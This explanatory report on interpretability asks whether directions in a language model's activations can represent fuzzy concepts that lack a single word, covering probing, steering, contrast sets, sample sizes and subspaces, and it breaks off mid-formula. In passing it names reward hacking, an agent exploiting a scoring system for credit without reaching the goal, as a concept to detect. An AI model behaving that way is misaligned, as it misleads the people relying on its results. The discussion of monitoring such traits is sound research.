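# Whether Directions in Language Models Can Represent Fuzzy Concepts That No Single Word Expresses, and How to Test It

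## Concept directions, words and fuzzy concepts

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as honesty, sadness or the Golden Gate Bridge. Papers also call it a concept vector or a feature vector. Researchers use concept directions to measure what a model is processing while it reads or writes, and to change what it writes. The best-known examples have ordinary names, but many of the properties that people would like to track in a model do not. For example, no English word means "confident prose that covers gaps in the reasoning", though any teacher would recognise this fault in an essay. Whether a model has a direction for such a concept, and how to test for one, are fairly new questions, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

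### What a direction is and how to read it

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. It passes them through a stack of layers, thirty or fewer in some models and eighty or more in others. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token position. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the activation at the first layer encodes little more than the token at that position, later layers add information computed from the context, and the model uses the last layer's activation to predict the next token.

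Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a model's average activation is (1.6, 1.8, 1.0) on texts that show some concept and (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) on contrasting texts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which happens to have length 1. Researchers call a direction of this kind a difference in means. Now take a new text with the activation h = (2, 1, 2). Its projection onto the direction is the sum of the products, entry by entry:

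h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0

The length of h is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and dividing the projection by this length gives a cosine of 0.67. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite. Another text, with the activation (−1, 2, 2), has a projection of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.33, so by this measure it shows the concept more weakly. Measuring activations in this way is called probing.

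Steering uses the same direction to change the model's activations. Adding three times v to the weaker activation turns it into (0.8, 4.4, 2) and raises its projection from 1.0 to 4.0. The remaining layers then use the changed activation, and if the direction represents the concept well, the text the model writes should show more of the concept.

Researchers test a probe on texts already known to have or lack the concept. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. If two texts with the concept score 2.0 and 1.5, and two without it score 1.7 and 1.0, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts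 from machine-written stories. With only eight stories on each side of a pair, the median AUROC on unseen stories was already between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. The AUROC always depends on which texts without the concept are used, so a probe may distinguish honest characters from liars almost perfectly and still fail to distinguish honest characters from merely blunt ones.

The simplest concept directions start from a word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses directions for fifty words, including "dust", "origami" and "secrecy". For each one, researchers gave a model the request "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. This method is quick and needs no example texts, but it requires a word for the concept.

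### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations. It grew out of arithmetic on word vectors. Early neural language models represented each word as one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is very close to the vector for "queen". They treated a relation between words as a constant offset. To complete "good is to better as rough is to …", they took the vector for "better", subtracted "good", added "rough", and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result. With their best vectors, they correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 such grammatical questions, compared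 with a small fraction of 1% for guessing.

That was striking for models that had only learned to predict words, though they still got most of the questions wrong. The arithmetic also works in newer models, with qualifications. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on Llama-2-7b and got 47% accuracy from the raw activations. Filtering the activations through the model components that copy word meanings raised accuracy to 80%. The paper's explanation is that an activation also carries spelling, capitalisation and grammar, which interfere with comparing meanings. Anyone who computes a direction from texts faces the same problem, since the direction may pick up the wording along with the idea.

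In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't rule out directions for others. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data.

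Research on the board game Othello shows how much the definition of a concept can matter. Researchers trained a model on records of Othello moves, then used linear probes to predict what was on each square. The probes were right 62 to 75% of the time when the stones were labelled black or white, but 99% of the time when they were labelled as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. The second labelling matched how the model represented the board. The words "honesty" and "sentiment" at least suggest how to define those concepts. No single word does this for confident prose that covers gaps in the reasoning, so researchers have to define that concept themselves. Finding a direction for honesty doesn't guarantee that one exists for this concept.

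### Five situations behind "no single word"

In this report, a concept is wordless if no single word in a given language expresses it, though a phrase or description may. People say "there is no word for it" much more loosely, about at least five situations that need different remedies.

Some concepts have a word that is missing from the model's vocabulary, so the model receives the word in pieces. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) simulated this by splitting 500 words that are normally single tokens, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". It derived a direction from the model's later activations after the model had processed the pieces, then compared it with the directions of the 500 intact words. The right word ranked first in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases across five models, while averaging the directions of the two pieces reached at most 66.8%. The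 models had in effect put the word back together. Concepts like "airport" do have words, and the difficulty lies with tools that can only look up whole tokens.

A fixed phrase is different because the language itself needs more than one word to express the concept. Neither word in "black hole" means a black hole on its own, and Gong and colleagues note that adding the directions for the two words gives the same result for "hole black". This problem comes up constantly with tools that read out one token at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the concept "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two separate tokens, and the person reading the output has to notice that they belong together.

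Some concepts have a word in one language but not in another. German has *Schadenfreude* for joy at another's misfortune, and Japanese has *komorebi* for sunlight filtering through trees. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, call this a lexical gap. They count a gap even where the target language has a set phrase, such as "black hole" in English, to avoid having to decide which phrases are conventional enough. They took emotion adjectives in Korean and English and measured how close each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language inside bilingual models, across thousands of combinations of model, method and sample. Words without a translation had weaker matches than other words in 94% of the combinations from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean. A classifier using such measurements distinguished them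 from other words with an AUROC of 0.81 and 0.76 respectively. The lack of a translation is therefore detectable in the model, as a matter of degree. These results do not show that the model lacks the concept when it works in English, because the measurement compares only individual words and cannot detect a concept that English takes a sentence to express.

Other concepts, such as confident prose that hides gaps in the reasoning, take a sentence to express in any language, or at least in any the researcher knows. Scherbakov and colleagues give many more examples, because the only human input to each of their 1,036 pairs is a sentence or two of description. For the pair "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", the description contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the scoring system for credit without achieving it. Another pair contrasts stating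 assumptions explicitly with burying them. The labels mean little to someone who hasn't read the description, and a slightly different description would pick out a slightly different concept.

A model may also contain patterns that nobody can describe, even in many words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general pattern in the board position may have prompted the move, one that human players had not thought of and still have not worked out. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes such cases from inventions like the mermaid or the centaur, which people can understand from a description because the parts are familiar. An untranslatable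 pattern would have no familiar parts, though researchers could still measure its structure.

The evidence for patterns of this last sort is thin. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that its researchers sometimes cannot make sense of the tokens read from an activation. They leave open whether these tokens reflect noise from the method, a concept without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) provide a firmer hint in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They found what they call machine-only synonyms, which are words that look unrelated to a human reader but cause similar behaviour in the model.

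Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether a pattern that people can't describe counts as a concept. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, include human understanding in the definition, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a property that some concepts have and others lack, and calls the second group underexplored. People can also come to understand patterns they didn't know before. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe how researchers extracted patterns from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, then taught them to four top grandmasters. They also concede to an opponent that any concept may be describable at sufficient length, and object mainly that such a description would be too cumbersome to use. If so, "indescribable" often means only "not yet described". A test against human judgement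 still needs some description, or at least examples that people can learn to sort, so it is most useful for concepts that a phrase or sentence can convey.

### Fuzzy and wordless are independent

A concept is fuzzy if membership is a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary. Fuzziness is unrelated to whether a single word expresses the concept. "Tall" is fuzzy and "even", said of a number, is sharp, though each is a single word. "Prime number below 50" is sharp, since exactly fifteen numbers qualify, but no single English word expresses it. Confident prose that covers gaps in the reasoning is a fuzzy concept that also lacks a word. It is fuzzy because prose can be more or less confident, a gap can be large or trivial, and no clear line separates covering a gap from merely omitting something.

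If a concept has no word, the researcher has no label to search for in a corpus and no settled usage to appeal to when two people disagree about an example. If it is fuzzy, some texts will be borderline, but computing the AUROC requires labelling every text as a case or a non-case. The researcher must either leave out the borderline texts, which makes the test easier, or force them to one side. Graded scores count in favour of a fuzzy concept only if they rise and fall with people's own judgements of degree, because a projection is a number on a continuous scale even when the concept is sharp, such as primes below 50. A fuzzy concept may have a clear best example at its centre, or its members may share only a loose family resemblance, and this affects whether a single direction is a suitable way to represent it.

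### What has to be shown

Subtracting any two average activations that differ gives a direction, so having a direction for a wordless concept shows little by itself. The direction must also respond to the intended concept and not to a neighbouring one. Whether it is distinct from other directions can mean several things, from having a low cosine with them to having separate effects when used for steering. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large projection onto a direction is evidence for a concept but not proof, since it may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

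The other question is how to show that the direction matches a concept people hold. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that a model's concept of sentiment or of good code differs from the human one, and they warn that researchers tend to see a familiar concept where the model's concept only overlaps with it. Their example is a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well and became known as the "sentiment neuron". Other people can object if an ordinary word doesn't fit a direction, but a private description in a researcher's notes gets less scrutiny.

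Both questions matter to people who monitor models. Activations carry information that the written answer leaves out, which is the reason *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives for monitoring them. But the traits that people most want to detect may not have simple names. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that a plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly in its readouts, even if the model represents it. A direction built for such a concept could detect it, if the direction measures what its builder intended. If a direction meant to detect confident prose that hides gaps in reasoning tracked only the confidence, it would flag a sound proof written in a firm tone and pass a hesitant paragraph with a missing step.

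## Specifying a concept without a word and extracting its direction

A difference in means requires two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, so specifying a concept means deciding what goes into each set. Researchers have used single words, texts that people had already labelled, and stories that a language model writes from a short description. The description works best for a concept that has no word, because it doesn't require an existing vocabulary or corpus. But the result then depends heavily on the contrast the researcher chooses.

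### Pairs of words

The neatest specification is a list of word pairs that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Park, Choe and Veitch gave this approach its mathematical form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). At the last layer, a model compares its activation λ with a list of numbers γ(y) that it stores for every token y, and the probability of y as the next token is proportional to e raised to the power λ · γ(y). For two tokens it follows that

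log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two stored lists is therefore a direction that controls how much more likely the model is to produce one word than the other. If the differences for many word pairs that differ only in gender point the same way, the shared direction represents gender. Lee and colleagues report that this worked in Llama-2-7b for gender, plurals, translation and the relation of a country to its capital, but not for the relation of a part to its whole. They also note that the theory covers only the last layer. Scherbakov and colleagues instead probe and steer in the middle layers.

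*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) objects that many concepts have no such pairs. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it untrue. A pair can also fit several concepts at once, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Adding more pairs reduces the ambiguity, but each new pair needs a word on both sides, and nobody could list such pairs for a concept like confident prose that covers gaps in the reasoning.

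Nguyen and Leng also use pairs, but of whole prompts. For each pair, they subtract one prompt's activation from the other's, scale the difference to length 1, and add up the results. If the differences scatter evenly around one true direction, the sum's direction is the maximum-likelihood estimate of it. The scaling keeps a pair with an unusually large difference from dominating the sum. For example, if the differences are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the scaled sum points along (1, 1), whereas a plain average would point along (3, 1).

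### Labelled texts

Researchers can also use texts that people have already rated. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) treats sentences at least one standard deviation above the average rating as positive and those at least one below as negative. It then subtracts the average of the negative group from that of the positive group. It uses a sentence-embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Leaving out borderline texts is reasonable when extracting a fuzzy concept's direction, as long as the researcher includes them when testing it.

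The method works only if the sentences' other properties average out, and they don't when one of them tends to accompany the label. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) took difference-in-means directions from two labelled datasets, one on the safety of model answers and one on biomedical questions, and split each direction into components. For most combinations of model and layer, the whole direction corresponded to a mixture of loosely related concepts, and the components were more uniform in meaning. The paper presents this as an existence proof and doesn't claim that every component is a concept people would recognise.

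The more basic problem is that wordless concepts don't come with labels. Reviews have star ratings, but nobody has rated a large collection of essays for how well they hide gaps in their reasoning. A researcher who commissioned such ratings would have to write instructions for the raters, and those instructions would already describe the concept.

### From a description to a direction

Scherbakov and colleagues start from short written guidance that contrasts each concept with a named opposite, its antagonist, and have language models write the texts. They drafted this guidance with help from language models and then finalised it themselves. One of their 1,036 pairs, "verbalizing uncertainty on fragile steps" versus "smooth confident prose over cracks", is very close to the example used so far.

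For each pair of a concept and its antagonist, a language model writes a setup with a protagonist and some constraints, then two stories from that setup, one showing the concept and one showing the antagonist. It does this ten times for each combination of ten genres, from diary to memo to fable, and five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German). This produces 500 matched pairs of stories, and a second model repeats the process, for a total of 1,000 stories on each side. All 1,036 concept pairs together have 2,072,000 stories, most of them a few hundred words long, which cost about $500 to generate, or 48 cents per concept pair.

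The model under study then reads the stories. Scherbakov and colleagues used six models of eight or nine billion parameters. At a given layer they recorded the activation at every token, dropped the first 50 tokens of each story, and computed

v = μ(concept) − μ(antagonist), where μ = (1/n) Σₓ (1/|x|) Σₜ h(x, t)

Here n is the number of stories on one side, |x| is the number of tokens kept from story x, and h(x, t) is the activation at token t of x. Averaging within each story first gives every story equal weight, regardless of length.

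The shared setup matters in this design because it limits differences in topic between the two sides of a pair. Scherbakov and colleagues also measured what the two sides have in common, as the distance of their joint average from the average of all stories. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, this common part was about as large as the contrast between the two sides (median ratio 0.95). If the antagonist stories had been about other subjects, the difference in topic could have been as large as the difference in concept.

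Scherbakov and colleagues do not report how many pairs are named with phrases, but they list the twelve whose directions depend most on whether the story reaches the model as a user's message, as an assistant's reply, or as a reply to a request that names both sides of the pair. Eleven of the twelve have a phrase on at least one side, such as "burying implicit assumptions", though the list is not a random sample. Most of the twelve concern how a response is produced or presented, including the reasoning procedure and the calibration of certainty. Directions for pairs about emotions and morals, such as comforting and tormenting, hardly change with the format. The effect is modest, with agreement between formats of 0.89 to 0.94 for the twelve, compared with medians of 0.94 to 0.97 for all pairs. But it is largest for the sort of concept that tends to lack a word, so it makes sense to extract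 such a direction in the format in which it will be used.

### What the antagonist contributes

A description of the concept alone does not determine a direction. Suppose that confident prose covering gaps has the average activation (2, 1, 0). One possible antagonist is tentative prose that admits its gaps, with the average (0, 1, 2). Another is equally confident prose that has no gaps, with the average (1, −1, 0). Subtracting each in turn gives

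(2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −2)

(2, 1, 0) − (1, −1, 0) = (1, 2, 0)

The cosine between these directions is 2 / (√8 × √5) = 0.32, so they are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. They can also rank two texts differently by how much of the concept each shows. For texts with the activations (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), the dot products are 4 and 0 with the first direction, and 2 and 4 with the second.

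The real pair about smooth prose over cracks shows why this matters, because its antagonist differs from the concept in both tone and openness about weak steps. Scherbakov and colleagues followed the direction through Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 698 science and mathematics problems. Correct solutions moved sharply towards the "smooth confident prose" side near the end, while incorrect ones stayed uncertain. Correct solutions should have fewer gaps to hide, so on a direction for hiding gaps they should have moved the other way, if at all. The result fits a direction that mostly tracks expressed confidence, and Scherbakov and colleagues describe it as an uncertainty feature. The evidence isn't conclusive, because about half of the 127 incorrect attempts never reached a final answer, which could explain why they showed no late rise in confidence. Still, anyone who wants to detect hidden gaps should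 add a set of stories with equally confident prose and sound reasoning.

In a simple image classifier for handwritten digits, too, a concept's direction depends on what the concept is contrasted with. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, computed the direction to the digit 0 from each of the other digits. The directions from 7 and 9 were similar, but the direction from 6 was quite different from the one from 7. Walker suggests that a 6 has to change in a different way than a 7 does to become a 0.

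A researcher can also contrast a concept with its absence. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, give the example of "This film is wonderful", which one can compare with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours". They call the first comparison bipolar and the second unipolar:

δ(bipolar) = μ(positive) − μ(negative)

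δ(unipolar) = μ(positive) − μ(neutral)

They shifted activations by the same distance along each direction and scored the shifted activations with a classifier that distinguishes the two opposites. Averaged over five models and three topics (sentiment, political stance and depressive language), the bipolar direction raised the evidence for the positive side by 0.29 standardised units and the unipolar one by 0.06. This comparison is biased towards the bipolar direction because the classifier had learned the same contrast. The unipolar direction is the better candidate for testing whether a text expresses any opinion.

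### Contrasting a concept with the average of others

Emotions seldom come in tidy opposites, and Sofroniew and colleagues took a different approach to them in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They contrasted each emotion with the mean of all the others. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) follows a similar recipe for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It averages the activations for each emotion, subtracts the mean of the six averages, and then removes background directions. To find the background directions, it takes neutral material and looks for the main directions along which activations vary, enough of them to explain at least half of the variance. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies a similar clean-up to two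 open models, using nine stories per emotion and forty neutral ones. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1, the cleaned direction is

v = u − (u · p₁)p₁ − (u · p₂)p₂ − …

where u is the average activation for the emotion.

Subtracting a general average avoids having to invent an opposite, which helps with concepts like surprise that have no obvious one. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the overall mean as a common heuristic when matched counterexamples are unavailable, and says this reduces the influence of a model's general biases. Methods that start from a single word subtract the average over 100 other words for a similar reason. According to *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), this removes the part of the activations that all words share.

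Scherbakov and colleagues have two objections to subtracting the mean of other emotions. One is that the direction's meaning depends on which emotions are in the set. Suppose that activations have two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for stillness, and that calm is at (1, 1). If the other emotions are mostly unpleasant and average (−2, 0), the direction for calm is (3, 1), mainly pleasantness. If the set contains more cheerful and excited emotions and averages (1, −1), the direction is (0, 2), purely stillness. If the researcher instead subtracts a named antagonist, such as anxiety at (−1, −3), the direction is (2, 4) regardless of which other emotions are studied.

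Scherbakov and colleagues also object that the stories for different emotions come from separate requests, so they may differ in topic, register and plot. Removing the directions along which neutral stories vary reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the accidental differences between two sets of stories may lie along other directions. The researchers give these objections as reasons for their own design but don't report a direct comparison between the two methods.

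For a concept without a word, a named antagonist seems the better default. Emotions form a familiar set whose average is a useful baseline, but confident prose that hides gaps has no obvious set of alternatives to average. However, a single antagonist may introduce a second difference, as tentativeness does here. Using two or three antagonists, each sharing a different feature with the concept, would reveal the extra difference.

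### How many stories a direction needs

Once the two sets are fixed, eight stories from each are enough to classify new ones fairly well. But when Scherbakov and colleagues extracted the direction twice from different samples of eight, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

| Stories per side | Median AUROC on unseen stories | Cosine between two independent directions |
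|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 (matched) | not reported | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 (matched) | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

A direction can be far from the ideal one and still classify well. If the texts with the concept cluster tightly around (3, 0) and the others around (−3, 0), the ideal direction is (1, 0). The direction (0.5, 0.87) is 60 degrees away, but the two groups' projections onto it are about 1.5 and −1.5, so it still separates them perfectly. Walker found the same on artificial data, where the classification loss stayed low while the direction rotated considerably. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that the direction is stable, and an unstable direction makes any comparison with other directions unreliable.

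The rate of improvement follows a simple rule. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the total variance of a difference in means is inversely proportional to the number of contrasting examples, if the concept examples stay the same. When both sides vary, their variances add. If each extracted direction is the true difference plus independent noise, the cosine between two of them is roughly

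1 / (1 + k/N)

where N is the number of stories per side and k is the number at which the noise is as large as the true difference. The figures for eight stories imply a k of about 9 to 13. With 128 stories the formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues measured. The larger samples did better than this k would predict. They kept each story with its matched partner, while the smaller samples drew the two sides independently, and their figures imply a k of only about 3. Matching seems to remove around three quarters of the noise variance. By this formula, an agreement of 0.95 takes roughly 170 to 240 unmatched stories per side, or 50 to 60 matched ones.

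These are typical values, and some concepts need more. Directions converge more slowly when the two sides use similar words. "Truthfulness" against "lying" is among the slowest 5% of pairs in all three models tested, even though both sides have ordinary names. Having a word for a concept therefore doesn't guarantee a stable direction. The AUROC from a pilot with eight stories per side helps predict which pairs will eventually be more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82.

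More stories from the same source can't correct a bias in that source. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the directions extracted from their two writing models' stories, using 500 stories per side from each model. The median cosine was about 0.87, well below the roughly 0.994 for samples of the same size that mix stories from both models. Each direction still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. Changing the genre or the language had a smaller effect than changing the model. Part of the direction therefore reflects how a particular model portrays the concept, and this comparison can't detect biases that both models share.

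In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) similarly found that seven ways of prompting Llama-2-7b-chat for the same behaviour gave clearly different directions that steered about equally well. In the same study, steering was more reliable when the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this agreement before using a direction, and low agreement may mean that the concept's description covers several different things.

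### Finding directions first and labelling them afterwards

The reverse route starts without any specification. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where most of the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on are zero for any given text. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which a direction is strongest and write a label for it. Lee and colleagues mention an early example from a small model, a direction for words beginning with "w". The best-known one is the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, which makes the model write about the bridge when researchers strengthen it.

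Methods that find directions without anyone having to think of the concept in advance are appealing for wordless concepts. But labelling those directions is still difficult, because a short name may fit only partly, as with the "sentiment neuron".

Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence that sparse autoencoders fail to recover a model's true features and do worse than simpler methods in practical tasks. Difference-in-means directions can outperform sparse autoencoders on benchmarks for detecting concepts and steering towards them. Some of the critical evidence comes from members of the same team, who have a competing method, but other groups have also reported negative results. The benchmarks use concepts that somebody has already described, which suits methods that aim at a given target. They are less useful for testing whether a sparse autoencoder can find a concept that nobody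 had thought of, and sparse autoencoders remain useful as a source of such candidates. A researcher who finds a promising candidate can describe it in a sentence or two, generate contrasting stories from the description, and check whether the direction extracted from those stories is similar to the one the autoencoder found.

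## Choosing between a line, a subspace and a region

Each extraction method above produces a single direction. Using one assumes that a concept varies by degree along a line, which suits some fuzzy concepts better than others. Work by philosophers and psychologists on how people handle such concepts gives some idea of when this assumption might fail.

### How people grade membership

Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the things people call games have no single feature in common. Board games, ball games and games of patience resemble one another in overlapping ways, which he called family resemblance. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues tested the idea on everyday categories. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) reports Rosch and Mervis's finding that people judge an item to be more typical of its category the more it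 resembles the other members. A prototype is the centre of such a category, roughly the average of its members.

Typicality is one sign that membership in a category comes in degrees. For example, a chair is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase. Another sign is that people are unsure whether some things, such as radios, are furniture. Non-members also differ, since people take longer to decide that a bat is not a bird than that a chair is not a bird.

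Barsalou studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as "things to take from one's home during a fire". That category includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, which have little else in common. People judged some members to be better examples than others, and these typicality gradients were as marked as those for common categories like fruit, although the made-up categories were much less established in memory. Most of these categories take a phrase to name, so people can evidently grade membership without having a word for the category. A language model may need the goal in its context before it computes anything similar. A researcher could test this by extracting the direction with and without the goal stated.

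### Why one direction often suffices

A line can be enough to represent a family resemblance concept. Suppose that a text belongs to a concept if it has at least two of three features. The members are then (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and no feature is common to all of them. The direction (1, 1, 1) gives the members scores of 2, 2, 2 and 3, and every non-member a score of 0 or 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups. Psychologists call such categories linearly separable.

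The scores also put the member with all three features first, as people judging typicality would. A direction is attractive for fuzzy concepts mainly because it gives each text a score. A borderline text can receive a middling score, and the researcher needs a threshold only when they must decide whether a text counts as an example. However, a projection has no upper limit, so it can keep rising past the prototype, where typicality peaks. The best examples of "lukewarm" are in the middle of the temperature scale, so distance from a central point suits it better than a projection.

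Linear separability seems to matter less to people than its convenience might suggest. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, found no evidence in four experiments that it is a major constraint on how people classify. In the data from that work that Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) reused in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, people made more errors on a separable category than on a non-separable one. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) argued that earlier studies had mostly used small, poorly differentiated categories. Its results with larger, better differentiated categories suggested a stronger role for prototypes and separability.

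In experiments, people learn some categories whose best classification strategy nobody can put into words, so these categories resemble wordless concepts. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, cite earlier reports that people learn such categories more easily when they are linearly separable. A line is therefore a sensible first guess for a wordless concept. But people can also learn categories that no line captures, so if a direction fails, the model may still represent the concept in another shape.

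### Where one direction fails

A reply's length doesn't suit the question if a simple question gets a long answer or a hard one gets a short answer. We can describe each reply with a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the question is hard and 0 if it is simple, and the second is 1 if the reply is long and 0 if it is short. Mismatched replies are then at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and well-matched ones at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Logicians call this pattern exclusive or, because a reply is mismatched when exactly one of the two numbers is 1.

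The mismatched replies and the well-matched ones both average (0.5, 0.5), so their difference in means is zero and gives no direction. No other direction separates the two groups with a threshold either. A direction (a, b) gives the mismatched replies scores of a and b, and the well-matched ones scores of 0 and a + b. A threshold t would have to satisfy a > t and b > t, but also 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t. The first two conditions imply that a + b > 2t. Since t ≥ 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every direction.

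The problem disappears if the model also computes whether both features are present and stores the result as a third number, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direction (1, 1, −2) then gives the mismatched replies a score of 1 and the others 0. So a concept may have no direction at one layer and a good one at a later layer, and a researcher should try several layers before ruling out a line.

A line fails more subtly for confident prose that covers gaps, because the concept requires both confidence and gaps. The direction (1, 1) adds the two scores, so a high score on one can make up for a zero on the other. A text that scores 1 for confidence and 1 for gaps gets a total of 2, but a sound proof in a very firm tone might score 3 and 0, and its total of 3 would rank it higher.

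### A distribution over directions

One alternative replaces the single direction with a whole distribution. In 2024, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts with and 5,000 without each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". They drew 1,000 texts from each side at random, trained a linear classifier on the activations, and kept its weights w as a direction. After repeating this 1,000 times, they fitted a normal distribution to the results, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace:

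w ~ N(μ, Σ), with Σ = diag(σ₁², σ₂², …, σ_d²)

Here μ is the average direction, and σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the variances of its d entries, treated as independent. For "bird", the classifiers' directions mostly had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. Directions drawn from within one standard deviation of μ agreed more closely, with cosines above 0.93.

Zhao and colleagues then steered Llama-2-7b-chat towards joy while it wrote angry film reviews. Directions from the middle of the distribution reached a joyfulness score of 2.98 at best, about the same as the 3.02 from a single classifier trained on all the data. Both did better than a difference in means, which scored 1.80. At those peak scores, text steered with directions from the distribution was more fluent than text steered with the single classifier (4.86 against 5.92, where lower is better).

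For this test, though, they averaged the sampled directions before steering, so the winning method also used a single direction. The spread of the distribution shows how much the estimated direction varies between samples of texts, so a sharp concept with few examples could have a wider spread than a fuzzy concept with many. The distribution is therefore more useful as an error bar on a direction than as a model of fuzziness.

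### Subspaces

A subspace keeps several directions at once. The clearest case is the circle on which some models place the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a feature really needs more than one dimension. It doesn't if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle passes both tests. With Monday as day 0, day k has the position

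(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a direction along that axis cannot tell them apart.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, moved the model's point on the circle to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle also has positions between the days, and "very late on Monday" is shifted towards Tuesday. But such features seem rare, or at least hard to find. Of 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions in GPT-2, three were the circles for days, months and years, and the researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable ones.

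Conceptors are a more general tool. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps each direction in proportion to how strongly the concept's activations use it. For N activations x, it is

R = (1/N) Σ xxᵀ, C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

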